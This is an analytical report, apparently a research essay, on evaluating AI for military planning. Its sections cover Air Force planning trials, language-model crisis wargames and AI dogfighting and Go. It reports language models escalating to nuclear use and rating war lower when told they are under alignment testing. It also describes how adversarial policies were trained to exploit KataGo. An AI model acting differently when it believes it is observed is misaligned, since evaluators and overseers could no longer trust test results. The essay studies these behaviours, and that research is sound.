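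A good reason to compare the best tool with typical people is that the Air Force can install the best program at every base but cannot copy its best officer. This reasoning holds only if the program that won in Las Vegas also does well elsewhere, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The published scores also leave out how well people did with the software's help, which the experiment was meant to test. One question in the request for proposals, reproduced by BidNet Direct, was how error-free the joint decisions of human and machine would be. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. A plan can evidently be useful, and perhaps pass as valid, while still needing much work.

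### What Red was doing

The fullest description of the enemy comes from DASH-2. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, then the squadron's director of operations, told DefenseScoop that it was a "generic red versus blue" scenario in which Blue's aircraft would cross to Red's side, bomb or shoot down something, and leave. Ohlund called the scenario dynamic, so events changed as the crews worked. But no published account of the 2025 experiments mentions a Red player who responded to Blue's plans, or a simulated battle to test whether a plan worked. The Air Force appears to have graded the plans without testing them against an opponent.

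The organisers' DASH-3 briefing included spreadsheets that gave each weapon's probability of defeating a given target, so nobody had to make that prediction.

A valid plan is not evidence of a correct forecast. For example, Blue can send a bomber to the warehouse by a northern or a southern route, and Red has one mobile missile battery, which can cover only one of them. The bomber has a 30% chance of success on the guarded route and a 90% chance on the other. Blue's software writes a plan for each route, and both are valid because they have enough fuel, suitable escorts and the right bomb. Red expects Blue to take the northern route because it is shorter, and puts the battery there. The two plans get the same grade, although the southern one is now three times as likely to succeed.

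A plan can also be invalid even though the forecast behind it is right. A crew might guess correctly that the battery is in the north and send the bomber south, but forget that it cannot get home without refuelling. Some of the human plans that failed in DASH-3 could have failed this way. The scores therefore give no evidence of whether the software anticipated an enemy better or worse than people did.

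Having many valid plans can still help, because Blue can toss a coin between routes, just as Red could between routes A and B. Blue's chance of success is then 60%, halfway between 30% and 90%, wherever Red puts the battery. With ten separate routes and one battery, choosing at random raises this to 84%. Random choice makes Blue harder to predict and doesn't require Blue to predict Red. Ohlund makes a related argument to Henley, that machines can explore many courses of action and so keep options open as the situation develops. But the benefit of random choice disappears if crews always pick the plan that the software ranks first, especially if Red has similar software and can work out which plan that is.

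Speed helps in a similar way. If Blue has its plan 18 minutes earlier and acts on it at once, Red has 18 fewer minutes to move the battery, and Blue does not need to forecast as far ahead.

### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the previous year's three tasks in the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or MASH. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one program recommended what to do about a target, a second ranked the weapons for doing it, and a third built the plan. Different teams had written the programs, and an Air Force system passed data between them.

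When programs are linked together, an early mistake can spoil every later step. If each step is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, all three steps will be right 91% of the time. For all 13 steps in the Air Force's model of battle management, the figure is 67%. The real rate could be higher because people may catch mistakes between steps, but Henley gives no validity figures for MASH.

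The evidence of faster work is mostly anecdotal. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, but could do five or six in that time with the software. By then the team had also practised for a week, and the developers had been changing the software in response to the team's comments. RAID's organisers had guarded against the effect of practice by sometimes running the software game first. In July, Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis of the data was continuing, with early signs of faster decisions.

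The next DASH, also in July, dealt with how to position and supply forces, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Call 02 DASH* (2026). It came closer to the problem of an enemy who reacts. A machine-written summary published with that solicitation lists "Counter-Move Assessment" among the tasks, which suggests that planners had to consider how Red might respond.

The Air Force announced the results on 8 September. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund says the experiment "focused on game theory", the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. He adds that the Air Force is moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" towards ambiguous problems in which crews must take the initiative and weigh trade-offs. Schultz, by then the squadron's commander, says the rules of engagement changed while the crews worked.

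These problems are harder than those of 2025, but a crew can analyse Red's options on paper without anyone playing Red. Henley mentions no Red player and gives no figures for the accuracy of forecasts or the validity of plans, so DASH-3 is still the latest round with a published comparison of quality. To compare how well the software and the crews anticipate Red's moves, the Air Force could play out valid plans from each against people like RAID's five wargamers, who would be free to study Blue's earlier plans and move the missile battery.

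## Language models in crisis wargames

A wargame can include an opponent who responds, which the DASH planning trials seem to have lacked. Researchers have tested large language models, the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT, in simulated international crises as advisers, rival leaders and the enemy. The options in these games range from diplomatic protests to, in some games, nuclear war. Most of the games measure how readily a model escalates, or raises the level of threat or force, and few measure whether it can predict what another player will do.

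### One crisis for experts and models

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 national security experts and three language models through the same fictional crisis, in which a swarm of small Chinese militia boats confronts an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The experts worked in 48 teams to advise the president, whose priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

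The game had two moves. In the first, each team recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the teams learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and that a misfire had caused casualties among the militia. China then either escalated or tried to keep the status quo, and the teams planned what to do next. They had 21 possible actions in all, including sanctions, cyberattacks and military strikes. The designers made sure none was clearly best.

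The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each game, one model wrote a discussion among six imaginary experts and then the team's choices. The researchers ran 80 games per set-up and compared how often the human and simulated teams chose each of 21 actions. The difference was not statistically significant for 16 actions with GPT-3.5, 10 with GPT-4 and 9 with GPT-4o, so GPT-3.5, the oldest and weakest model, resembled the experts most.

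This test of resemblance is lenient because 48 human teams are too few to reveal moderate differences. By a rough calculation, if half of the human teams chose an action, a model could choose it in a third to two-thirds of its games and still count as a match.

The three models were sometimes more cautious than the experts. In the first move, all three were more likely to order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets automatically. In the second move, all three favoured a surge in arms production, and GPT-4o also favoured special operations. GPT-3.5 was the most confrontational of the three and the most likely to fire on the Chinese boats. Telling it the president's priorities made it fire more often, even though these included avoiding escalation.

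Human teams that began with de-escalation turned aggressive in the second move 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o.

The simulated discussions were poor. The experts in them made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team did, which is a serious failing in a tool meant to predict how a particular commander would act.

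The researchers had told the models to reproduce the behaviour of human teams accurately. Differences between a model and the experts may therefore reflect poor forecasting rather than the model's own preference for force. On this reading, the experiment is a rare test of how well software predicts people's choices in a crisis, and the models did only moderately well. But it tested predictions of average behaviour on the American side, not of any one opponent's behaviour, and it did not compare the models with human forecasters.

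### From the 2024 models to later ones

The other well-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), simulated eight imaginary countries over 14 days. In each simulation, a single model controlled all eight countries. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback. All five showed some escalation, often sudden and hard to predict. The countries tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Because the study had no human players, it cannot show whether people would have been more restrained.

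Both studies are now out of date because their models are several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3.2. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine, including Claude Opus 4.6. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested the most recent and largest set, 20 models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

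None of these four studies put human experts through the same crisis. They allow comparisons between models, but not between models and people.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne's models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, one with the better nuclear arsenal and the other with the larger army. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn had three stages. A model first assessed the situation, including whether its rival had acted as announced in the past and how accurate its own forecasts had been. It then predicted the rival's next action and gave its reasons and its confidence. Finally, it announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Each model could consult a record of its rival's last five turns, and the worst deceptions stayed on record for longer.

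The actions formed a ladder of 30 steps. Players saw only verbal descriptions, but Payne gave each step a number: −95 for complete surrender, 0 for a return to pre-crisis positions, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a tactical nuclear strike, 850 for a threat to destroy cities, and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war.

Because the rival's real move came out at the end of each turn, Payne could score the forecasts:

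| Forecaster | Average error, in ladder points | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% | −6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% | +43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% | −55 |

A positive bias means that rivals acted more aggressively than the model predicted. GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals' aggression, while Gemini overestimated it.

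These forecasts can be checked against what the rival did, which most wargame studies don't allow, but the numbers are hard to interpret. The steps are unevenly spaced. Recalling an ambassador scores 10 and raiding across the border scores 50, so a model that predicted the first when its rival did the second was within 50 points. Mistaking a tactical nuclear strike for the next step up, an attack on a base in the enemy's homeland, was an error of 125. The models also faced different mixtures of rivals and scenarios, so their scores are not strictly comparable. The table also has no simple benchmark, such as always predicting that the rival will repeat its last move, which might do very well against a rival that seldom changes course.

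The averages also do not show the errors that decided games. In a crisis with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and thought the resolve of its rival, GPT-5.2, might be cracking. It predicted that GPT-5.2 would choose a nuclear demonstration (250 points). GPT-5.2 instead threatened strategic nuclear attack (850 points) and won. In another game, Gemini expected GPT-5.2 to make an all-out conventional effort, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes.

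Both forecasters had relied on GPT-5.2's record of restraint, which put them in the same position as Blue's software when Red switched from route A to route B. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 built that reputation in order to exploit it.

#### GPT-5.2 and the deadline

To compare behaviour across games, Payne took the highest step each model reached in each game. For GPT-5.2, the median was 175 in games without a deadline, which corresponds to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games with a deadline it was 900, halfway between a threat to destroy cities and a final nuclear warning. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of those with one.

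GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice, both times because a random accident, allowed by the game's rules, pushed its nuclear-level action further up the ladder. It had chosen 950 and 725. Using those choices instead of the accidental results would lower the median from 900 to about 790, still far above 175.

It is less certain whether the deadline itself caused the change. Payne built deadlines into particular scenarios and did not play each scenario both with and without one. The scenarios with deadlines were also more alarming. Payne told players in one that the side that struck first would probably survive, and in another that defeat would destroy the regime and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadline therefore can't be cleanly separated from the effect of the scenario's content. The closest evidence to a controlled comparison is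 Payne's remark that GPT-5.2 had de-escalated in the first-strike scenario in earlier rounds with no enforced deadline, but Payne gives no figures.

Even so, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended crises would have badly misjudged what it did in the others.

#### No concessions

No model in any game chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Threats rarely worked, and opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action.

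Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules discouraged concession. Each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the higher step, in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. A player who conceded while the rival pressed on lost ground, and the rules gave no reward for a settlement. Human players might also have refused to concede.

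### A machine plays Russia

In the games above, models either faced other models or played alone. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game in which a model faced people. George Mason University's National Security Institute ran it in November 2025 with fifteen defence attachés and other military representatives from twelve NATO countries. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform under naval escort in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, and the players had to agree on a response. An off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia over five turns.

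The institute instructed the model to weigh Russia's strategic aims and the influence of its institutions, with Putin's regime counting most. The instructions also included a penalty for risking escalation, based on the chances of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest in Russia.

The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia then judged how realistic the model's behaviour was, and they recognised its mixture of pressure and deniability. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coastguard ships, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged film of the boarding to make Norway look like the aggressor. The attachés split over whether to press on or hold back, much as a real alliance might.

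The specialists mainly complained that the simulated Russia was too sensible. It made no nuclear threats, never acted out of anger and used none of the direct contact between leaders that they associate with Putin. Its plans also ran without the corruption, delays and bad information that hamper real Russian operations. Some participants thought it kept up the same pressure whatever NATO did. It also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms on natural gas shipments that Russia does not make.

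Wolfe traces some of the excessive caution to the instructions, which penalised escalation and did not describe Putin's temperament. A better prompt might make the simulated Russia more convincing, but not necessarily more predictive.

Suppose that Russia has four plausible replies to the boarding and is equally likely to choose each. A model that picks any of the four will seem realistic to every specialist, but it will match Russia's actual choice only a quarter of the time. The specialists' understanding of Russia may also be wrong or out of date, in which case they could rate a model highly because it repeats their mistakes. Wolfe concedes that validating the accuracy of such behaviour "remains inherently difficult".

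This hardly matters for some purposes, such as finding out where the members of an alliance disagree. That requires a plausible opponent who asks awkward questions, and ChatGPT managed that. It does matter to a commander deciding where to put the guns, who needs the correct one of the four replies.

### Where the escalation comes from

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the rules helped make ChatGPT's Russia cautious and Payne's leaders aggressive, since the first wargame penalised escalation and the second rewarded it. League and Dawson, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear powers. When the players set their own aims, they carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side, Red, extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the crisis again ended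 peacefully. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

This fits the idea that models escalate because a game gives them a goal that escalation serves. Others blame the training text, which the nuclear policy analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie say contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot distinguish between the explanations. Their players wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, which may also matter.

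Payne's tournament suggests that a model's choices depend on both the model and the game. All three models had the same rules, but only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, so the game alone cannot explain their choices. GPT-5.2 behaved in opposite ways in different scenarios, so a fixed disposition does not fully explain its behaviour.

League and Dawson propose a fairly cheap experiment to settle the matter. It would use one version of one model and one crisis, and vary only whether the game sets the goal and whether players choose from a menu. They estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. They point out that repeating a single set-up does not reveal its bias, because every run shares it.

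The U.S. Air Force is developing AI for its own wargames under the name WarMatrix. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports a talk on 30 November by Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's Studies and Analysis division. Niewood said the Air Force planned to use the same AI tools for the Blue and Red sides, and suggested building "personas" of commanders and operators. A year earlier, the service had asked companies for software agents that could represent "every entity" in a game and play against each other or against people.

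Such simulations would be most valuable and hardest to check when the adversary is China, because Chinese forces have fought no recent major war to show how their commanders behave. Niewood noted that adversaries "may think differently than we do". If one model plays both sides, its tendencies may shape Red's decisions as well as Blue's, and Blue's plans could succeed against an enemy that thinks like Blue. Personas are supposed to prevent this, but in 2024 they failed to make a team of pacifists act differently from a team of sociopaths. The Air Force would need to show that newer models pass this basic test.

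### Answers that shift

A model that simulates a particular enemy should give much the same answer when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues tested this with 151 nuclear policy scenarios, such as whether to escalate in a crisis or join an arms control agreement. They varied the country making the decision and some of the wording, then gave every prompt to each of eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

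On the escalation prompts, which offered five options, a model's five answers to the same prompt all agreed only 43% of the time. A model that gave one favourite answer to each prompt 84.5% of the time would match that rate (0.845⁵ ≈ 0.43), but at least four of its five answers would then agree on about 83% of prompts, and in the study they did so on only 67%. More likely, the models answer some prompts very consistently and others almost at random. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, so some of the disagreement may come from a preference for options in certain positions.

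Seven of the eight models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea than when advising any other country. This might be a sound judgement about North Korea or a stereotype, and the benchmark's results cannot show which, because its questions have no correct answers. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike made three models choose nuclear options more often.

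Touchent found that the language of the prompt could change a model's decision in a wargame. The model advises the only country with nuclear weapons, whose leaders expect to win against an opponent that cannot retaliate. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of runs in English and 13% in Japanese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in both languages.

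The language of the reasoning seems to matter more than the language of the question. With an English prompt, Claude launched in 93% of runs when Touchent told it to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, Claude often brought up the human toll, which the prompt never mentioned. But adding the instruction to reason in English had raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, so one extra sentence in the same language had as large an effect as any translation.

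Language models also answer differently when told they are being tested. Chupilkin asked 20 models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a war. The scenarios differed in five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. In half of the runs, the prompt began with an extra sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, the average rating fell from 20.72 to 7.29, and it fell for every model.

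The sentence also changed which factor most affected the ratings. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models, while with it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12. Because the sentence both announces a test and mentions human values, the experiment can't determine which of the two caused the change. Either way, a model that looks restrained in an obvious safety test may weigh the same facts differently when it advises a military staff.

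#### Turning escalation down

Small changes can also make a model less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran a version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 1 to almost 0 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking it to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Giving it a summary of research on escalation made little difference.

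Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. Their evidence comes from one small model and ten runs of each version, but it does show that escalation in these games is not inevitable. A lower escalation score need not mean better advice, however, and they admit that the game does not measure whether countries achieved any aim other than avoiding escalation. Asking a model that plays the enemy to be calmer could even do harm, because it would act more calmly whether or not the real enemy was calm.

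### What a scorable test would need

The crises are fictional, so most of these results cannot be checked against real events. Nobody can find out, for example, what China would have done after the misfire. Even the outcome within a game may depend on the referee. In Rivera and colleagues' study, the referee was GPT-3.5, which described the consequences of each day's actions.

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much an AI referee's rulings vary between runs, using 378 player actions from nine games and keeping the dice rolls fixed. Rerunning the referee changed 3–6% of the outcomes when it had to start from a number in a rulebook, and 14–16% when it could set the difficulty freely. Epstein did not measure whether the rulings were right.

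A forecast of a human opponent's next move can be scored without a referee by comparing it with the move the opponent makes. RAID's forecasts in street fighting could be scored this way because it faced live opponents. Payne's three stages could be used to do the same for a crisis if people played one of the two countries. The human Red team would write down its move before each turn. The software and a human staff would have the same information, and each would give probabilities for every option.

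Suppose Red can hold, probe or attack. The staff gives these moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the software says 70%, 20% and 10%, and Red probes. Adding up the squared errors for the three moves gives:

Staff: 0.5² + (1 − 0.3)² + 0.2² = 0.78

Software: 0.7² + (1 − 0.2)² + 0.1² = 1.14

The staff wins this turn because it gave a higher probability to what happened. One turn proves little, but a game like Lamparth and colleagues', with 48 teams and two moves each, would provide 96 such comparisons. The organisers should also score a forecaster that always expects Red to repeat its last move, since software that cannot beat that rule is of little use. After a few rounds, they should show Red the earlier forecasts and reward it for proving them wrong, to test the software against an adaptive adversary.

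League and Dawson suggest other benchmarks. Game theory can identify the best move in a simple game, but a real enemy may not play it. A model's choices could also be compared with real historical decisions, but it may have memorised them from its training data. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, the AI-played France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Forecasts of real events that occur after a model's training ends would avoid that problem and involve a real adversary, but those events would mostly be protests, exercises and border incidents. The upper half of Payne's ladder would remain untested, because no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war.

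## Software against human pilots in air combat

A fight between two aircraft usually has a clear winner, so it is easier to score than a crisis wargame. At close range it also rewards anticipation, because each pilot has to aim for where the other aircraft will be. In 2020 a program beat an experienced American fighter pilot 5–0 in a simulator, and the U.S. Air Force has since flown AI-controlled jets against crewed ones. The best evidence on how far to trust such victories comes from the board game Go, where researchers learned to beat programs stronger than any human player.

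### How a program learns to dogfight

Dogfighting programs learn by trial and error with a score, a method called reinforcement learning. They learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action, such as turning or firing the gun, based on the position, speed and heading of both aircraft. At first the actions are nearly random. After each batch of simulated fights, the training algorithm makes actions that led to better results than expected more likely in similar situations, and the others less likely.

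A policy of this kind can answer an opponent's next move without ever forecasting it. Suppose Blue is behind Red, and Red is about to break left or right. Blue has to commit to a turn first, and its chances of winning are:

| | Red breaks left | Red breaks right |
|---|---|---|
| Blue turns left | 70% | 10% |
| Blue turns right | 20% | 90% |

In the training fights, Red breaks left 80% of the time. Blue therefore wins 58% of fights by turning left (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10%) and 34% by turning right (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 90%), so training steers the policy towards turning left. Blue then flies as if it had forecast Red's break, although the 80% figure is not written down anywhere in the policy. Against a new opponent who always breaks right, the same policy wins 10% of the time, much as the software that always predicted route A failed once Red switched to B.

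Blue could protect itself by choosing its turns at random, going left 54% of the time. It would then win about 47% of fights whatever Red did, giving up 11 percentage points against the usual opponent to guard against an unusual one. Self-play, in which a program fights copies of itself that exploit its habits as it learns, can push the program towards such a balance. Idealised versions of self-play provably reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but practical versions may stop well short of it.

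The forecast is implicit in the policy, so nobody can score its accuracy as DARPA scored RAID's. Only the results of fights are available, and they depend on reaction speed and aim as well as anticipation.

### AlphaDogfight, 2020

DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials over three days in August 2020. According to The War Zone's *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight*, programs from eight teams first fought five types of simulated adversary supplied by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Heron Systems, a company with 30 employees, placed first. On the last day, its program faced an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger", who had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft and had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. The program won all five fights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily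 Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*.

Five straight wins make it likely that the program was better than Banger at this game, but they don't show by how much. A program that won only 55% of such fights would win five in a row about once in 20 attempts. The result also comes from only one pilot, who had five fights to work out how the program flew.

The game also favoured software. The program had complete and exact information about both aircraft, which Aviation Today (2020) noted never happens in real combat. The simulator could give Banger only part of this information, according to Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020). RAID's first experiments had also removed the fog of war, but for everyone.

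Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who co-hosted the broadcast, called the program's aiming "superhuman". An aircraft flying at 550 miles an hour covers about 60 metres in a quarter of a second, so a program that reacts that much sooner has a large advantage even if it doesn't anticipate its opponent's moves. Head-on gun attacks may also account for some of the margin. Safety rules keep pilots from practising them because the aircraft could collide, whereas a collision in a simulation harms no one.

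Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the DARPA programme, said that the trials were meant to increase trust in AI, whichever side won. DARPA had not set out to measure anticipation.

### The X-62A and its successors

Testing then moved to a real jet, the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force modified so that software can fly it. It made 21 test flights for DARPA between December 2022 and September 2023. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes the results as the first flights of an AI-controlled F-16 against a human-piloted one at dogfighting range. The two aircraft went as far as "nose-to-nose" engagements, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

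DARPA did not disclose who won. When reporters asked, the programme manager said that the question "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance of the testing" and that the purpose was to show that such software could be tested safely (Defense One, 2024). In a video quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the Air Force's Test Pilot School, says it "misses the point" to see the project as teaching a jet to dogfight.

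Both explanations are reasonable, since flying two fighters close together without a collision is an achievement whatever the score. But the flights then provide no evidence on whether software anticipates better than a pilot. Neither does the ride that Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, took in May 2024. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) describes the jet pursuing a crewed aircraft at more than 550 miles an hour, but a pursuit with the secretary on board demonstrates confidence in the software rather than testing it against a pilot.

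The Air Force has since begun to upgrade the X-62A's sensors and computers, and the flights of April 2026 addressed one of the weaknesses of AlphaDogfight by making the software find its opponent with a real infrared sensor. Such a sensor detects heat from another aircraft and gives its direction much more readily than its distance. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) identifies the target as a T-38 training jet. The official account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, does not mention a win or loss, or any attempt by the target to escape.

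In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also flying an ordinary F-16 with an added control kit and a pilot on board who could take over with a switch. DARPA gave no results against an opponent. In the same month, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions* that an American combat drone had fired a live air-to-air missile, which was a test of a weapon rather than of skill against an adversary.

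By autumn, AI-controlled aircraft were routinely flying mock dogfights, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, and DARPA was turning to combat beyond visual range. Combat at that range should depend less on reflexes and aim and more on guessing what the enemy intends. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who then ran DARPA's programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in the confusion of war.

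The 5–0 result from 2020 is therefore still the clearest public score between software and a fighter pilot. Even if the later scores are published and favour the software, most will come from fights against pilots who had little chance to study it.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Programs have played Go better than any human since the 2010s. KataGo, one of the strongest, learned by self-play and is free to download. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to beat it without building a better Go player.

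A second program, the attacker, trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It started with random play and faced early, weak versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones.

The other change was in how the attacker predicts its opponent's moves. Before each move, KataGo searches through possible continuations on the assumption that its opponent will choose moves as KataGo would. The attacker also searches ahead, but it uses a copy of KataGo to predict KataGo's moves. It could run that copy on any position, though it could not inspect the numbers inside. The attacker could therefore predict its opponent's moves well, while KataGo's predictions relied on a wrong assumption about how the attacker would play.

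The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. When Wang and colleagues added a rule against premature passing, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then repeated the training against the patched program and produced a new attacker that used a different method. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

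The new attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At ten million steps, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

KataGo beats professionals and the attacker beats KataGo, yet amateurs easily beat the attacker, because it plays Go badly and its moves work only against an opponent that misjudges rings of stones. A ranking based on results against ordinary players would put the attacker near the bottom and would not show that it can beat KataGo.

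One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then used the trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. For comparison, when Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, played KataGo in 2026, the organisers gave him a two-stone head start and extra time to make the match roughly even, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

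### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained the ring trick. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against one of the retrained versions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against the improved program (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). They also tried two defences of their own. They had KataGo and an attacker take turns training against each other for nine rounds, and they built a Go program on a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the old type was the cause of the weakness.

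| Program under attack | Attacker | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring trick | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | Trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
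| The same | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer program | Adapted ring trick | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences had some effect. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move. But each defence left a weakness that a newly trained attacker could find, often with a small fraction of the computing power used to train the defended program. Most of the new tricks were variations on the ring that a human would recognise at once.

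Tseng and colleagues also found that patching a known trick took much less computing power than finding a new one. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. Defence still fails because the attacker moves last, and a defender can't be trained against a trick that hasn't been found yet.

KataGo's developers were still correcting blind spots in 2025, and in August 2026 they began to switch its training to transformer networks, which they describe as stronger than all earlier models. The project has reported no tests against newly trained attackers in its updates, so it is unclear whether the current version has the same weakness. Its higher ratings do not show that the weakness is gone, because they come from games against other KataGo networks.

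Go may be unusual, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Evidence from other games is mixed. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trained attackers exposed weaknesses in programs for the fighting game Street Fighter, and these were hard to remove with existing training methods. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a small three-player version of the game, Solly became harder and harder for attackers to exploit as it trained, although other attackers might still find weaknesses.

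### From the Go board to the air

An enemy air force would find this kind of attack much harder to develop. Wang and colleagues had a copy of KataGo, could consult it as often as they liked, and lost nothing when an attempt failed. A pilot who tries an unproven trick on an armed drone may be shot down. When Wang and colleagues tested their attacker against Leela Zero, a Go program it had never trained against, it won 6.1% of games. At that rate, the air force would need about 48 fights to have a 95% chance of at least one win, and it would also have to work out why the trick had worked.

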